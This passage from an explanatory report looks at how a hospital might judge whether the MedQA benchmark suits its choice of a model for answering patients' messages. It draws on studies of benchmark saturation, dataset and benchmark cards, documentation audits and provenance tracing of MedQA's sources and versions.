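Liu and colleagues also reanalysed recordings of 36 people who thought aloud while using Pneuma-Seeker, a tool that uses a language model to find tables, combine them and draft an answer to a question. One version offered only a chat, and the other added a sidebar showing the intermediate steps, code and source tables behind the answer. The questions came from law and environmental science, and included how consistent the sources were in US data on consumer fraud.

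Participants checked a good deal. One recomputed a comparison by hand and found that the tool had matched records by beach name, although different beaches can share a name. Participants trusted an answer more when they could trace it back to the data. But they mostly checked whether the tool had used the data correctly. They paid less consistent attention to how the data was collected and how complete it was, although both had mattered a lot to the people in the survey and interviews. This is a problem because an answer can follow correctly from a table that does not suit the question. Some participants also checked less carefully when the output looked reasonable, including one who accepted the tool's summary without comparing it with the file.

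The two groups differed in their people, tasks and setting, so the comparison cannot prove that the tool caused the shift. It probably did, though, because the sidebar made one kind of check much easier than the other. Software for running benchmarks could have the same effect. If it lists every MedQA question next to the model's answer and the reference answer, the hospital can easily confirm that a score of 91% was calculated correctly, and may then feel that it has checked the benchmark even though it has learned nothing about patients' messages.

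### How accurate quick judgements are

Unlike the studies discussed so far, Koesten measured whether people chose the right data, in an experiment with 174 people, most of whom used data in their work. Each received three imaginary assignments, such as a report on how the gender pay gap had changed across British industries, and chose useful datasets from ten search results per assignment. Everyone saw titles, publishers and file formats. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw either the first few rows, a written summary, or the same summary laid out as a table. Nobody could open the datasets. Three experts had judged all 30 results beforehand and, by majority vote, rated 12 relevant.

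People did badly, picking about ten datasets on average, of which between 3.5 and 3.9 were relevant, depending on the group. Picking ten of the 30 at random would have found four on average. Yet their average confidence in their choices was between 3.5 and 3.9 on a five-point scale. Format made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who saw summaries as tables were significantly more confident than those who read the same content as prose.

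The results may be this close to chance partly because the experts applied a different standard, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately. Each group had only about 40 or 50 people, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between formats. It also tested only the quickest stage of screening. Even so, people missed about two thirds of the relevant datasets, which gives the hospital a reason to be careful about what it discards. It would be safer to drop a benchmark at this stage only for a fact that clearly prevents it from supporting the claim, such as questions in the wrong language.

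### Which signals carry over to benchmarks

The criteria in the list don't cover scoring rules or whether a model has already been trained on the data, because those questions don't arise with ordinary datasets. The hospital therefore has to work out how useful each familiar criterion is when the dataset is a test.

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence of how people use benchmarks, from interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used them in research, policy or product development, or had decided against using them. Participants in all three areas found benchmarks useful for comparing models. A bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it approved. Those working on products and policy usually wanted further evidence before an important decision, and one participant researching medical benchmarks said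 that multiple-choice results did not reflect clinical practice. The sample was small and partly recruited through personal referrals, but the pattern fits the more modest use of MedQA, weeding out models that lack basic medical knowledge, and that is reason enough to keep MedQA on the list for now.

**Original purpose.** The purpose of an ordinary dataset helps explain what its makers recorded and what they threw away. Koesten gives the example of faulty car park sensors that sometimes report more cars than there are spaces. Someone who wants to know how full the car park is will correct those readings, which removes evidence that someone else would need to judge how reliable the sensors are. Examiners wrote MedQA's questions to test future doctors, and Jin and colleagues reused them to test machines. An exam for medical students can leave out abilities that the rest of their training covers,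 such as talking to a worried patient. A model has not had that training, so its exam score is less informative than a student's. As with other facts about how a benchmark was built, the hospital learns more from a mismatch in purpose than from a match.

For a table of countries, coverage means which countries and years it includes. For a benchmark, it means which topics are included and also how closely the items resemble the tasks the user cares about. One of Koesten's interviewees said that snake bites in Brazil are recorded in cities, although the snakes live in the countryside. Medical exam questions may have a similar gap for a hospital that wants a model to answer patients' messages. They could include every specialty and still leave out the hard part of that task, since they rarely resemble the vague, incomplete messages that patients write.

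**Preview.** Reading a few items probably reveals more for the effort than any of the other checks. Ten MedQA questions are enough to see how little they resemble patients' messages. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees recommended reading the questions in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge benchmark, and called them "awful". But a few items won't show how many reference answers are wrong or whether the rest of the benchmark is similar. Making items easy to preview also creates a problem that ordinary data don't have. Model developers can collect any public item, so the benchmark may be harder to keep out of training data.

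**Documented use.** An earlier analysis of an ordinary dataset can show how to load the files, which columns are unreliable and what sort of question the data can answer. A published MedQA score shows only that someone ran the test, not whether the result helped anyone choose a model well. Developers also decide which scores to put in their announcements. The hospital should look for a report in which someone chose a model by its MedQA score and then checked how the model did with patients. Such a report would be more useful than a large number of published scores, even if the result was disappointing.

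### Popularity

If a benchmark is widely used, the hospital may find scores for all three of its candidate models without running anything. A researcher whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed also valued the fact that "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". But developers may have tuned their models towards a popular benchmark for years, and its questions may have spread across the web. If so, its popularity should count against it.

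Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested part of this worry on 60 text benchmarks. They looked at saturation, which occurs when the best models score so similarly that the benchmark can no longer tell them apart, usually near the highest score anyone achieves. Their index compares the gap between the best model's score *s*₁ and the fifth-best model's score *s*₅ with the standard error (*SE*) of that gap:

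*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

A value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7).

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of test items with its square root. Suppose the top five models on MedQA score between 94% and 96% (invented numbers). MedQA has 1,273 questions, and the square root of that is about 36, which gives a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points and an index of 0.86, so MedQA would count as highly saturated. With all 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points and the index is below 0.01, so MedQA would fall in the lowest category. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but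 only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. Their comparisons between benchmarks are thus more reliable than the figure of 29.

Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, as feared. But they were also older, and once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age, the remaining correlation was 0.22 and not statistically significant. The number of developers' reports that used a benchmark had almost no relationship with saturation. Age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors in a model that included all the factors, although the rise with age was not significant on its own. With only 60 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of popularity.

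So the evidence that popularity itself makes a benchmark less useful is fairly weak. The hospital doesn't need to guess from citation counts, because it can compare the differences between its three candidates' scores with the margin of error. If the candidates are within a point of each other on MedQA, the ranking is of little use to the hospital.

Akhtar and colleagues did not test whether contamination is related to a benchmark's popularity. A widely discussed benchmark plausibly leaves more copies for a model to learn from, but the hospital would have to check each model for contamination. The usual precaution is to keep the test items private. The four benchmarks in the sample with private test data were about as saturated as the public ones, but four is too few to support a firm conclusion, and a benchmark can saturate without a leak if models improve.

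Popularity also affects how many faults people know about. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data, for 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were older on average, perhaps because builders have become more careful or because more people had had time to examine them. An obscure benchmark may have no reported errors only because nobody has looked for them.

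### A known provider

Most of the researchers whom Gregory and colleagues surveyed treated a respected name as a sign of care, which is reasonable. With a benchmark, though, it is easy to trust a name for work that someone else did. MedQA's questions have some of the prestige of medical licensing exams, but the exam boards did not select the questions for MedQA, remove an answer option or decide to use the result to test machines. The boards' reputation is a reason to trust the questions as exam questions for people, and Jin and colleagues' reputation is a reason to trust how they assembled them, but neither is a reason to use the scores to choose software for a hospital.

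Access to the provider may be more useful than the provider's reputation. The hospital could ask Jin and colleagues how many questions came from mock tests, or whether anyone has reported wrong answers since 2020. They could not say whether a model released this year had trained on the questions. Only the model's developer might know that, and the developer wants to sell the model. The hospital should therefore ask both for written answers, and ask the developer how it searched its training data for the test questions, because the hospital cannot check a bare assurance.

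## What dataset and benchmark cards record, and how complete they are

The hospital has kept MedQA on its list and now reads the benchmark's documentation, which is mostly the research paper by Jin and colleagues. Many newer datasets and benchmarks also come with a structured document, usually a datasheet, a data card, a Croissant file or a benchmark card. These four formats overlap a good deal, but only benchmark cards have fields for how to score a model's answers.

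### What each form covers

Gebru and colleagues arrange the questions in a datasheet by the stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several of the questions bear on the hospital's claim. Makers should state whether the data are a sample from a larger set and, if so, how they verified that the sample is representative. MedQA's makers would have to answer that they took exam questions they could find free online, which doesn't make them representative of what patients ask. Makers should also list known errors and any tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also moved the legal and ethical questions, which had their own section in an early draft, into the other sections because product teams tended to avoid that section.

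The data card template by Pushkarna and colleagues covers 31 themes, including the original sources, typical and unusual examples, and how the makers validated the data. Each theme has questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, the broad question is whether the dataset contains any, the middle one is which of them the makers collected on purpose, and the most detailed one is why they did so and how it might affect use of the data. Software can often answer middle-level questions, such as those about size and summary statistics, better than people can. Software is less suited to the most detailed questions, which are about decisions that people made and may never have written down. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the broad questions were the easiest to answer but not very useful, while the most detailed ones were the hardest to answer and helped readers assess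 risks.

Croissant is a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets and their structure. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, already required a Croissant file with every dataset submitted to its track for evaluations and datasets. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, an announcement by the track's chairs (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), adds a requirement for "Responsible AI" fields, which mainly cover the data's limitations, known biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. Authors can fill in the fields with an online editor or, where necessary, link to the relevant part of their paper. A validator checks that the file is complete and correctly formatted.

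Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS (2026)), an automated report shows whether the links work, the hosting platform is valid and the required fields are present. Reviewers then judge whether the text in those fields is adequate, and they may not use language models for this. They should also check that the submission explains which evaluative claims the dataset supports, on what assumptions and with what limitations. A submission with empty or placeholder text may be rejected without a full review. These rules apply only to new submissions, so MedQA's creators never had to meet them.

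Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *BenchmarkCards*, designed a form specifically for benchmarks of language models. It has fields for the goal, the intended audience, known limitations and out-of-scope uses, as well as the metrics, how to calculate them, how to interpret a score and how the makers validated the benchmark. Sokol and colleagues illustrate the form with two benchmarks that a buyer might confuse because both deal with offensive or unfair output. BBQ measures whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions, and RealToxicityPrompts measures how readily a model produces toxic text when it continues a sentence. A company that wants to filter abusive text needs the second, and the cards make that fairly obvious. (Raman and colleagues' form has almost the same name, but Sokol and colleagues' has no side for the user to complete.)

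The table below lists the main fields in these forms, what ordinary software can check about each one, and how each one bears on the hospital's claim that the model with the highest MedQA score will need few safety corrections.

| Field | What software can check | What the hospital could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Files, links and licence | Whether the links work and the files load | Whether it can run the benchmark at all |
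| Number of items and splits | Whether the counts match the files | How large the margin of error on a score will be |
| Sources and collection | Whether links to the sources work | Whether the items resemble outpatients' messages |
| Who wrote and checked the reference answers | Whether the field has an entry | How far to trust the answers, and which country's practice they follow |
| Scoring rule | Whether the published code gives the stated score for a given set of answers | Whether a point on the benchmark has much to do with a safe reply |
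| Goal or construct | Whether the field has an entry | Whether the makers set out to measure what the hospital cares about |
| Intended users and uses | Whether the field has an entry | Whether the makers had a similar use in mind |
| Limitations and out-of-scope uses | Whether the field has an entry | Reasons to drop the benchmark |

Software can check the first two rows almost completely, but those rows have little to do with patients. The last three rows matter much more to the hospital, but a simple validator can only confirm that someone filled them in.

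### Cards that software drafts and checks

A language model can do more than a validator because it can compare a card's statements with other documents. In *Auto-Benchmark Card*, Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) use this ability in a system that writes benchmark cards in Sokol and colleagues' format. They argue that writing cards by hand is too much work for most benchmark makers, and cite an earlier study of model cards, the equivalent documents for AI models, in which only 14% of the cards mentioned risks and 96% of those were identical.

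The system first looks up the benchmark in Unitxt, an open library of ready-made evaluation set-ups. From there it finds the benchmark's research paper, which it converts into plain text, and its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. A language model fills in the card from this material, and another tool adds likely risks from a fixed list.

The system then checks its draft. A language model splits the card into small statements that can be true or false, such as "the English part contains 12,723 questions". For each one, the system searches the collected material for relevant passages, and a program called FactReasoner scores how well they support the statement, from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means strong support, near 0 means the passages contradict the statement, and around 0.5 means the evidence is inconclusive. Statements with low scores go either to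 a person or back to the language model, which rewrites them using only the relevant passages.

This should catch many of the mistakes a language model makes when it summarises a long paper. But the system checks the card against the same material it used to write it. Suppose a benchmark's paper stated that doctors had confirmed every reference answer, when they had checked only a few dozen. The card would repeat the claim, the search would find the sentence in the paper, and the statement would score close to 1. To discover the error, someone would have to ask the doctors or look at the items and their records.

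A statement can also be true but misleading. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark whose source describes it as mainly English and Spanish, with some questions on Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass the check. They suggest a separate test for whether the card leaves out anything important.

Hofmann and colleagues give no figures for how accurate the finished cards are. The nearest evidence comes from Sokol and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards from benchmark papers and then asked the papers' authors to check them. Of the 25 authors who replied, 10 said everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. The corrections covered dataset sizes, where the data came from and whether people or models had done the labelling, all of which the hospital might rely on. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current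 model would probably make far fewer mistakes, but its cards would still depend on what the paper contains.

Gebru and colleagues also opposed automation because they wanted makers to read the questions before collecting any data, since an awkward question might lead them to build the dataset differently. Software that drafts a card for a finished benchmark may save its users time, but the card comes too late to improve the benchmark.

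### How complete the documents are

The first large counts of dataset cards predate most of today's benchmarks. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face as of March 2023. Only 7,433, or 30.9%, had a dataset card with any text in it, though these accounted for 95% of downloads. Yang and colleagues used software to check the cards for the five sections that Hugging Face recommends. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had something in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards that nobody had downloaded.

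It isn't clear whether good cards attract users or makers take more care over the cards of datasets that many people use. Even the popular datasets' cards offered little help to someone in the hospital's position. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, biases and other limitations, made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70%. Five people also rated a random sample of 150 cards, and the average score for guidance on usage was 1.14 out of 5.

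Also in 2024, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two members of the team reviewed each benchmark by hand and agreed on a score for every criterion: 15 if the benchmark met it fully, 10 if partly, 5 if the makers mentioned the issue without addressing it, and 0 if they did neither. The average score was 10.1 for documentation, about the score for partly meeting a criterion, and 6.2 for implementation, which includes working code. The makers of 17 of the 24 benchmarks provided no easy way to reproduce the results in their own paper.

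Such an average gives comments in the code as much weight as a discussion of the benchmark's limitations. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that their assessment is not enough to judge whether a benchmark suits a specific use. They also did not assess whether each benchmark measures its construct, because they said this would take experts in each field.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger audit. It combined automatically drafted benchmark cards with published test results and information about the models tested. Each of 635 benchmarks was scored on how many of 28 fields contained information, with partial credit for partly filled fields. The median was 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Nearly all the benchmarks had the basic facts needed to report a score, but fields that describe the benchmark itself, such as its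 goals and limitations, were mostly empty.

The 10.7% figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is, because it partly reflects what the software managed to collect. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from Hofmann and colleagues' system. For the other 424, any field that the project fills from such a card stayed empty, even if the benchmark's paper covered the matter in detail. The median benchmark was very probably among these 424. The figure is still a reasonable estimate of how much someone would find if they relied on this kind of database and never opened the papers, as many busy buyers might.

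Evaluation Cards also records how each developer ran the test, which a benchmark card leaves out. In the project's example, GPT-5 was reported to score 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but the score was for a version called MATH-500, as run by the company Artificial Analysis. MedQA scores can differ in similar ways, so if the hospital collects published scores for its three candidates, it needs to know whether each developer used the same questions, instructions and settings.

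A hospital comparing three models by their MedQA scores will often be unable to find out which settings produced them. In the June 2026 data, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature (which controls how random the answers are). For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the model's developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may have been in the original reports but lost when the results were entered into the database. Still, when more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A gap that large could easily reverse the order of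 the hospital's three candidates, so the hospital would be wise to run MedQA itself if it intends to use the scores.

### Documented sources, undocumented users

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, October 2026) audits whether documentation covers the people a benchmark is for. It distinguishes source users, whose writing and judgments went into a dataset, from target users, whose needs the scores are supposed to reflect. Its example is a medical benchmark made from professional exam questions and used to evaluate systems for clinicians, which is close to the hospital's own case. The benchmark's documentation may show where the questions came from without explaining how the scores apply in different healthcare settings.

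The study covered 16 resources: 11 text benchmarks, including MedQA, and five large collections of captioned images. Two doctoral students in computer science, one of whom co-wrote the study, read the public documentation and scored each resource on six criteria. For each criterion, a resource received 0 if the documentation didn't address it, 1 if the documentation addressed it explicitly, and 2 if the documentation provided something a user could inspect, such as a data field, an annotation procedure or a scoring rule. The two readers disagreed on one of the 96 scores.

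| Criterion | Resources that at least mention it | Resources that provide something inspectable | MedQA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source users | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Target users or setting | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Annotators | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Local conventions, such as spelling and units | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| How scoring treats alternative answers | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Web addresses, language tags and similar source data | 6 | 5 | 1 |

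All 16 had inspectable documentation of their sources, but none had any of their target users. MedQA's total of 7 out of 12 was the highest of any text benchmark, and no image collection did better. The hospital is therefore reading about one of the better documented resources in the study, but still can't tell from the documents whether the benchmark scores apply to its patients.

The scoring scheme may partly explain the contrast between 16 and 0. A maker can easily provide something inspectable about sources, for example by naming the exams. It is less obvious what would count for target users. A study of whether scores predict results for a particular group would presumably qualify, but that is evidence about the benchmark and takes far more work than a line of documentation. Every resource also got the same score on each of these two criteria, so the scheme can't separate better resources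 from worse ones on either. The hospital can still use the finding that nobody documented target users in an inspectable way, because it means that choosing a different well-known benchmark would probably not solve the problem.

Nayeem and Rafiei also searched the text benchmarks for spellings, date formats, clock times and units of measurement, and counted how many were American. In all 11 benchmarks most of the matches were American, from 62.4% in MedQA to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Only MedQA's documentation mentioned local conventions at all. Without spelling, MedQA's American share fell to 44.3%, perhaps because medicine uses so many metric units. The difference in conventions matters fairly little to a British hospital, because a model that knows what "anemia" means will cope with "anaemia". Counting spellings also can't show whether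 American and British doctors would treat a patient differently.

In the image collections, they counted how often the captions mentioned each country. The United States came first in four of the five, with between 13.6% and 21.2% of the captions that they could assign to a country. Iceland came first in the fifth, possibly because of repeated content. Countries with larger economies generally appeared more often (average correlation 0.78). A user could not have learned this from a list of the source websites, which again suggests that knowing where data come from is different from knowing what they cover.

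DROP is a benchmark of questions about short passages of text, and many of the questions require counting or arithmetic. It got full marks for documenting its scoring rule. Its strict measure gives credit only if an answer matches a reference answer after some cleanup of details such as punctuation. Nayeem and Rafiei took answers that earned full credit and rewrote them without changing the meaning, by switching to British spelling or writing "21 April" instead of "April 21". The score fell from 100% to 33.3%.

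The test used only 12 pairs of answers to 11 questions. The number marked correct fell from 12 to 4, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 36 to 92 percentage points. The starting score was 100% because 11 of the 23 candidate answers were dropped for not getting full credit. The result therefore can't show how often a real model loses marks for valid wording, which might be rare. On DROP's more lenient measure, which gives credit for overlapping words, the average fell only to 77.2%. Reordered dates lost nothing on this measure because the words were the same, but changed spellings lost 45.7 points on average.

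A similar test on TruthfulQA had milder results. One of its scoring methods compares an answer with lists of right and wrong answers, and counts it as correct if it is more like a right answer than a wrong one. In 33 rewritten pairs, similarity to the right answers fell, but the verdicts hardly changed. On two of the reported measures, the share of answers judged correct stayed at 97.0%.

DROP's scoring rule was documented and published, but it still rejected correct answers. Outsiders could test the rule only because it was published. The hospital doesn't face this problem with MedQA, where the model only picks a letter. It would face it with a benchmark that compares drafted replies with a reference answer, because the same advice, such as telling a patient to come in tomorrow, can be worded well in many ways.

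### Whether cards change what readers notice or choose

A card might still be worth having if it helps people choose better benchmarks. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people who had evaluated AI models: six doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical sales engineer. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants described how they find and choose benchmarks, then reviewed a sample card. Most said cards like it would help them choose and understand benchmarks. They particularly liked the sections on methods, validation and risks. One said the overview would be "enough for me to decide whether this would be useful or not".

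That last comment is encouraging if the person is screening dozens of benchmarks, but worrying if they are about to buy something. Nearly all the interviewees also wanted to see an example input and output, which the template did not include, and several wanted a direct comparison with similar benchmarks. The request for examples was reasonable, since reading a few items is a quick way to see what a benchmark involves.

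The authors who checked the cards were also positive, but both studies collected opinions. Sokol and colleagues didn't compare people who had a card with people who had only the paper, or ask anyone to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose and then check whether the choice was good. The interviewees were also mostly researchers, and other users, such as hospital managers, might notice different things.

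Some evidence suggests that documentation prompts people to ask questions they would otherwise have missed. Pushkarna and colleagues describe a team at Google that wrote a data card for a set of images labelled with people's apparent age. The card showed that almost 40% of these labels were "unknown". Internal reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable, and asked how the labellers had decided when to use "unknown". The card alerted the reviewers to the problem, but they needed to talk to the dataset's makers to judge it. This is one case, reported by the people who invented data cards.

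Yang and colleagues tried to estimate how documentation affects a dataset's popularity. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card, then deleted the section on how to use the data from cards that had one. The predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. The study measured only this change in prediction and did not show the shortened cards to users. If makers of popular datasets tend to write such sections, the model would learn to associate the sections with downloads even if they had no effect. A dataset can also be popular without suiting a given purpose.

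The five raters' overall opinion of a card depended most on how comprehensive it seemed, and longer cards seemed more comprehensive. This is reasonable for judging the card, but readers can easily extend their good opinion of it to the dataset it describes. Koesten's experiment gives some indirect support for this concern, since putting a summary in a table made people more confident without significantly improving their choices.

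### How much a complete card should change the hospital's mind

*An illustration with invented numbers.* Suppose the hospital thinks a benchmark is as likely to suit its purpose as not. Suppose also that 80% of suitable benchmarks have complete cards, and so do 60% of unsuitable ones. The hospital finds that the benchmark's card is complete. The chance that it is suitable is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57

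or 57%, up from 50%. If the card had been incomplete, the chance would have fallen to 33%. With these numbers, an incomplete card is a stronger reason for doubt than a complete card is for confidence.

Assuming a 50% chance that a benchmark is suitable is also optimistic for a hospital looking through general medical benchmarks. If only one in ten suits the hospital's purpose, a complete card raises the chance that a given benchmark is suitable from 10% to about 13%.

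The gap between the 80% and the 60% matters, but its true size is unknown. None of the audits described here compared the completeness of a benchmark's documents with independent evidence of whether it suited a use. BetterBench comes closest. It found that benchmarks with higher design scores also tended to have higher combined scores for implementation, documentation and maintenance, with a correlation of 0.69. This suggests that makers who design a benchmark carefully also tend to do the other work carefully. But many of the design criteria concern whether the makers described something, such as the ability they were testing, so the correlation partly compares one set of documents with another. A benchmark may also be well designed for a purpose other than the evaluator's.

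Supporters of documentation can reply that better forms and stricter rules would widen the gap in completion rates between suitable and unsuitable benchmarks. In the illustration, as many as 60% of unsuitable benchmarks have complete cards because anyone can fill one in. If a form required evidence that scores predict results in a named setting, a benchmark without such evidence couldn't honestly have a complete card. If that reduced the share from 60% to 20%, a complete card would raise the probability that a benchmark is suitable from 50% to 80%. NeurIPS takes a step in this direction by instructing reviewers to check which claims a dataset supports, and on what assumptions. Reviewers can object to a vague answer that a validator would accept.

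This seems right about demanding fields, but a mandate can also have the opposite effect. If every maker has to complete the form and the fields are easy to fill, both suitable and unsuitable benchmarks will have complete cards, and the hospital won't be able to use completeness to distinguish them. Makers under pressure also take shortcuts. When Pushkarna and colleagues followed teams at Google, they found that people copied finished cards from similar datasets instead of starting with the blank template, which produced identical but inaccurate answers. Some entered "N/A" when they weren't sure. An audit that only checks whether fields contain text would count the copied answers as complete, and possibly the "N/A"s.

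The better argument for mandates is that they give users more information. The calculation above is based only on whether a card is complete, not on its contents, and a single honest entry can matter more than whether the other fields are filled in. If a rule had required MedQA's makers to name their intended users, they might have written "researchers who develop methods for answering questions from textbooks". Anyone at the hospital could quickly have seen that this didn't cover choosing software to write to patients.

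## Tracing where the test items came from

So far the hospital has read what MedQA's creators chose to document. It can now check that account by tracing the questions back through the people and processes that handled them.

### Provenance as a graph

A provenance record can be pictured as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for such records, has three kinds of point. An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a dataset or one version of a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, as when a program copies questions from a website. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. The arrows point back in time, from a result to the activity that produced it, and from that activity to the entities it used.

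*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She traces the chart back to a man called Derek, who used a list of regions to group figures from a government dataset, then drew the chart for a company called Chart Generators Inc. The mistake could be in the dataset, the list, the grouping or the drawing, and she knows whom to ask about the last two.

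In a PROV graph for MedQA, the file of test questions would be an entity, the random split would be the activity that produced it, and Jin and colleagues would be the agents. PROV treats each revision as a new entity, so the questions before and after Jin and colleagues deleted a wrong option are two entities, even though people call both MedQA.

A PROV record is still only somebody's account. Two people can record conflicting accounts of the same thing and both will be valid PROV, according to the documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard. The standard also lets people record who made a provenance record, which helps readers decide which account to believe. Cheah and Plale (2014), in *Provenance quality assessment methodology and framework*, argue that anyone who uses provenance to judge data needs to know how good the provenance is.

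### Ready-made questions about the graph

Real provenance graphs can be very large, and most people don't want to read them. Chapman, Allen and Blaustein therefore designed Fitness Widgets, ready-made queries that each user can adapt to search the graph (*It's About the Data*, 2012). They thought the criteria for good data depend on the user, the task and the situation, so they didn't write a single list.

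In one example, Ann and Bob can each use either an original intelligence report or a revision that is newer but draws on a foreign source. Ann worries that a foreign government might plant false information, so she should choose the original. Bob should choose the revision because he wants the latest information. Both search the same graph, and neither report is better in general.

One widget lists everyone who has held the data, and another calculates the age of its sources. A third shows a red light if anyone has marked one of the sources as tainted. Users can also enter their own good and bad terms, which show green or red when the search finds them. By default, the overall result is green if every query is green, and yellow if the results are mixed, but users can change how the results combine. They can also search in reverse for all the reports that pass their tests.

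The hospital might ask for a red light if any of a benchmark's sources is an American exam. A research group comparing two methods wouldn't care about that, but would want to know whether both methods ran on the same version of the questions.

These queries search only the provenance record, not the data, so a widget couldn't detect a wrong answer in MedQA. They also depend on how the record is worded. If someone had entered MedQA's source as "medical board exams", a search for official exams would show green, whether or not that description was correct. Chapman and colleagues built the widgets into a working provenance system but don't report testing whether the widgets helped people choose better data.

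A provenance graph can also extend forwards from a dataset to record how people have used it. *Data Reuse Fitness Assessment Using Provenance* (2016) calls this record "forward provenance" and proposes using it to judge whether the data are fit for further reuse.

### Seven steps to trace

For a benchmark, it makes sense to begin with the original source and work forwards, since later steps can inherit faults from earlier ones.

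| Step | Fault it can expose | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original source and its purpose | The source served other people or another goal | The items share a format, place or period that doesn't match the new use |
| Selection of items | The makers took whatever was easy to get | A few topics or sources dominate, and nobody can name the larger set that the items represent |
| Authorship of reference answers | The wrong people, or people without clear rules, decided what counts as correct | Experts reject many answers, often for the same reason |
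| Filtering | The makers removed items in a way that favours some models | A model used in the filtering scores far below others of similar ability |
| Translation or rewriting | An item changed its meaning or lost information | The wording is odd, or an item has no right answer or several |
| Version | People compare scores from different sets of items | Copies differ in the number of items or answer options |
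| Split | Near-copies of test items are in the training split | Trained models do better on items that have a near-copy than on items that don't |

A source's purpose affects even the small details it records. Börjesson, Huvila and Sköld interviewed ten archaeologists and heritage professionals about what they need to know before they reuse data (*Information needs on research data creation*). One example in the paper is a piece of broken pottery, which a museum will catalogue in less or different detail than a specialised research database. Someone who finds a feature left blank in the museum's record can't tell whether the pottery lacked it or the museum had no reason to record it.

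Filtering is easy to overlook because the removed items are no longer there to inspect. Suppose a benchmark's makers want hard questions, so they try 100 candidates on model A, which answers 60 correctly, and keep only the 40 it got wrong. Model B is equally good, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's. On the remaining questions, A will score about 0% and B about 60%. Anyone who sees only the finished benchmark will think B is far better. An evaluator should therefore ask which models the makers used as filters, and be wary of comparing those models, or close relatives of them, with others.

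### From exam-preparation websites to the MedQA file

The abstract of the MedQA paper describes the questions as coming from professional medical board exams and doesn't mention that mock tests were also a source. According to the appendix, Jin and colleagues copied the American questions from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that help students prepare for the exam but don't set it. The Taiwanese questions do come from the government's official examination website. The paper doesn't identify which of the American questions, if any, have appeared in a real exam, so the exam boards' reputation may be a reason to trust only a few of them as exam questions.

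Jin and colleagues selected questions that were free online. Each record in the released file is labeled with the stage of the American exam it prepares for, either Step 1 or Steps 2 and 3, but not with the website it came from. Step 1 mostly tests the science behind medicine, and the later steps are closer to patient care, so the hospital could use these labels to score its three candidates on the later steps alone.

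The reference answers came from the same websites as the questions. Jin and colleagues don't name the people who wrote the answers, describe any check of them by doctors, or give dates for the questions. An answer about treatment may reflect American guidance from before 2020, so a model that follows current British guidance could lose marks.

The filtering looks harmless, since Jin and colleagues don't mention using any model to choose questions. Shuffling the options also spread the correct answers fairly evenly. In the American development questions, A is correct least often (22.5%) and B most often (27.1%), so a model that always picked B would do barely better than chance. Translation affects only the Taiwanese questions, which they ran through Google's translation software to test English-language models on them.

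The version of MedQA is more of a problem. Ecosyste.ms' *MedQA*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, reproduces the download instructions, according to which the release includes a separate four-option version of the American questions because the paper reports results for four options. The main files have five options. Other people have since uploaded copies elsewhere. Medplexity's *MedQA*, a documentation page for an evaluation library, shows that the library loads one of these copies from Hugging Face, and the name of the subset it loads doesn't include the number of options. Alaa and colleagues found that models do worse with more options, so the hospital can't compare one supplier's score on four options with another's on five.

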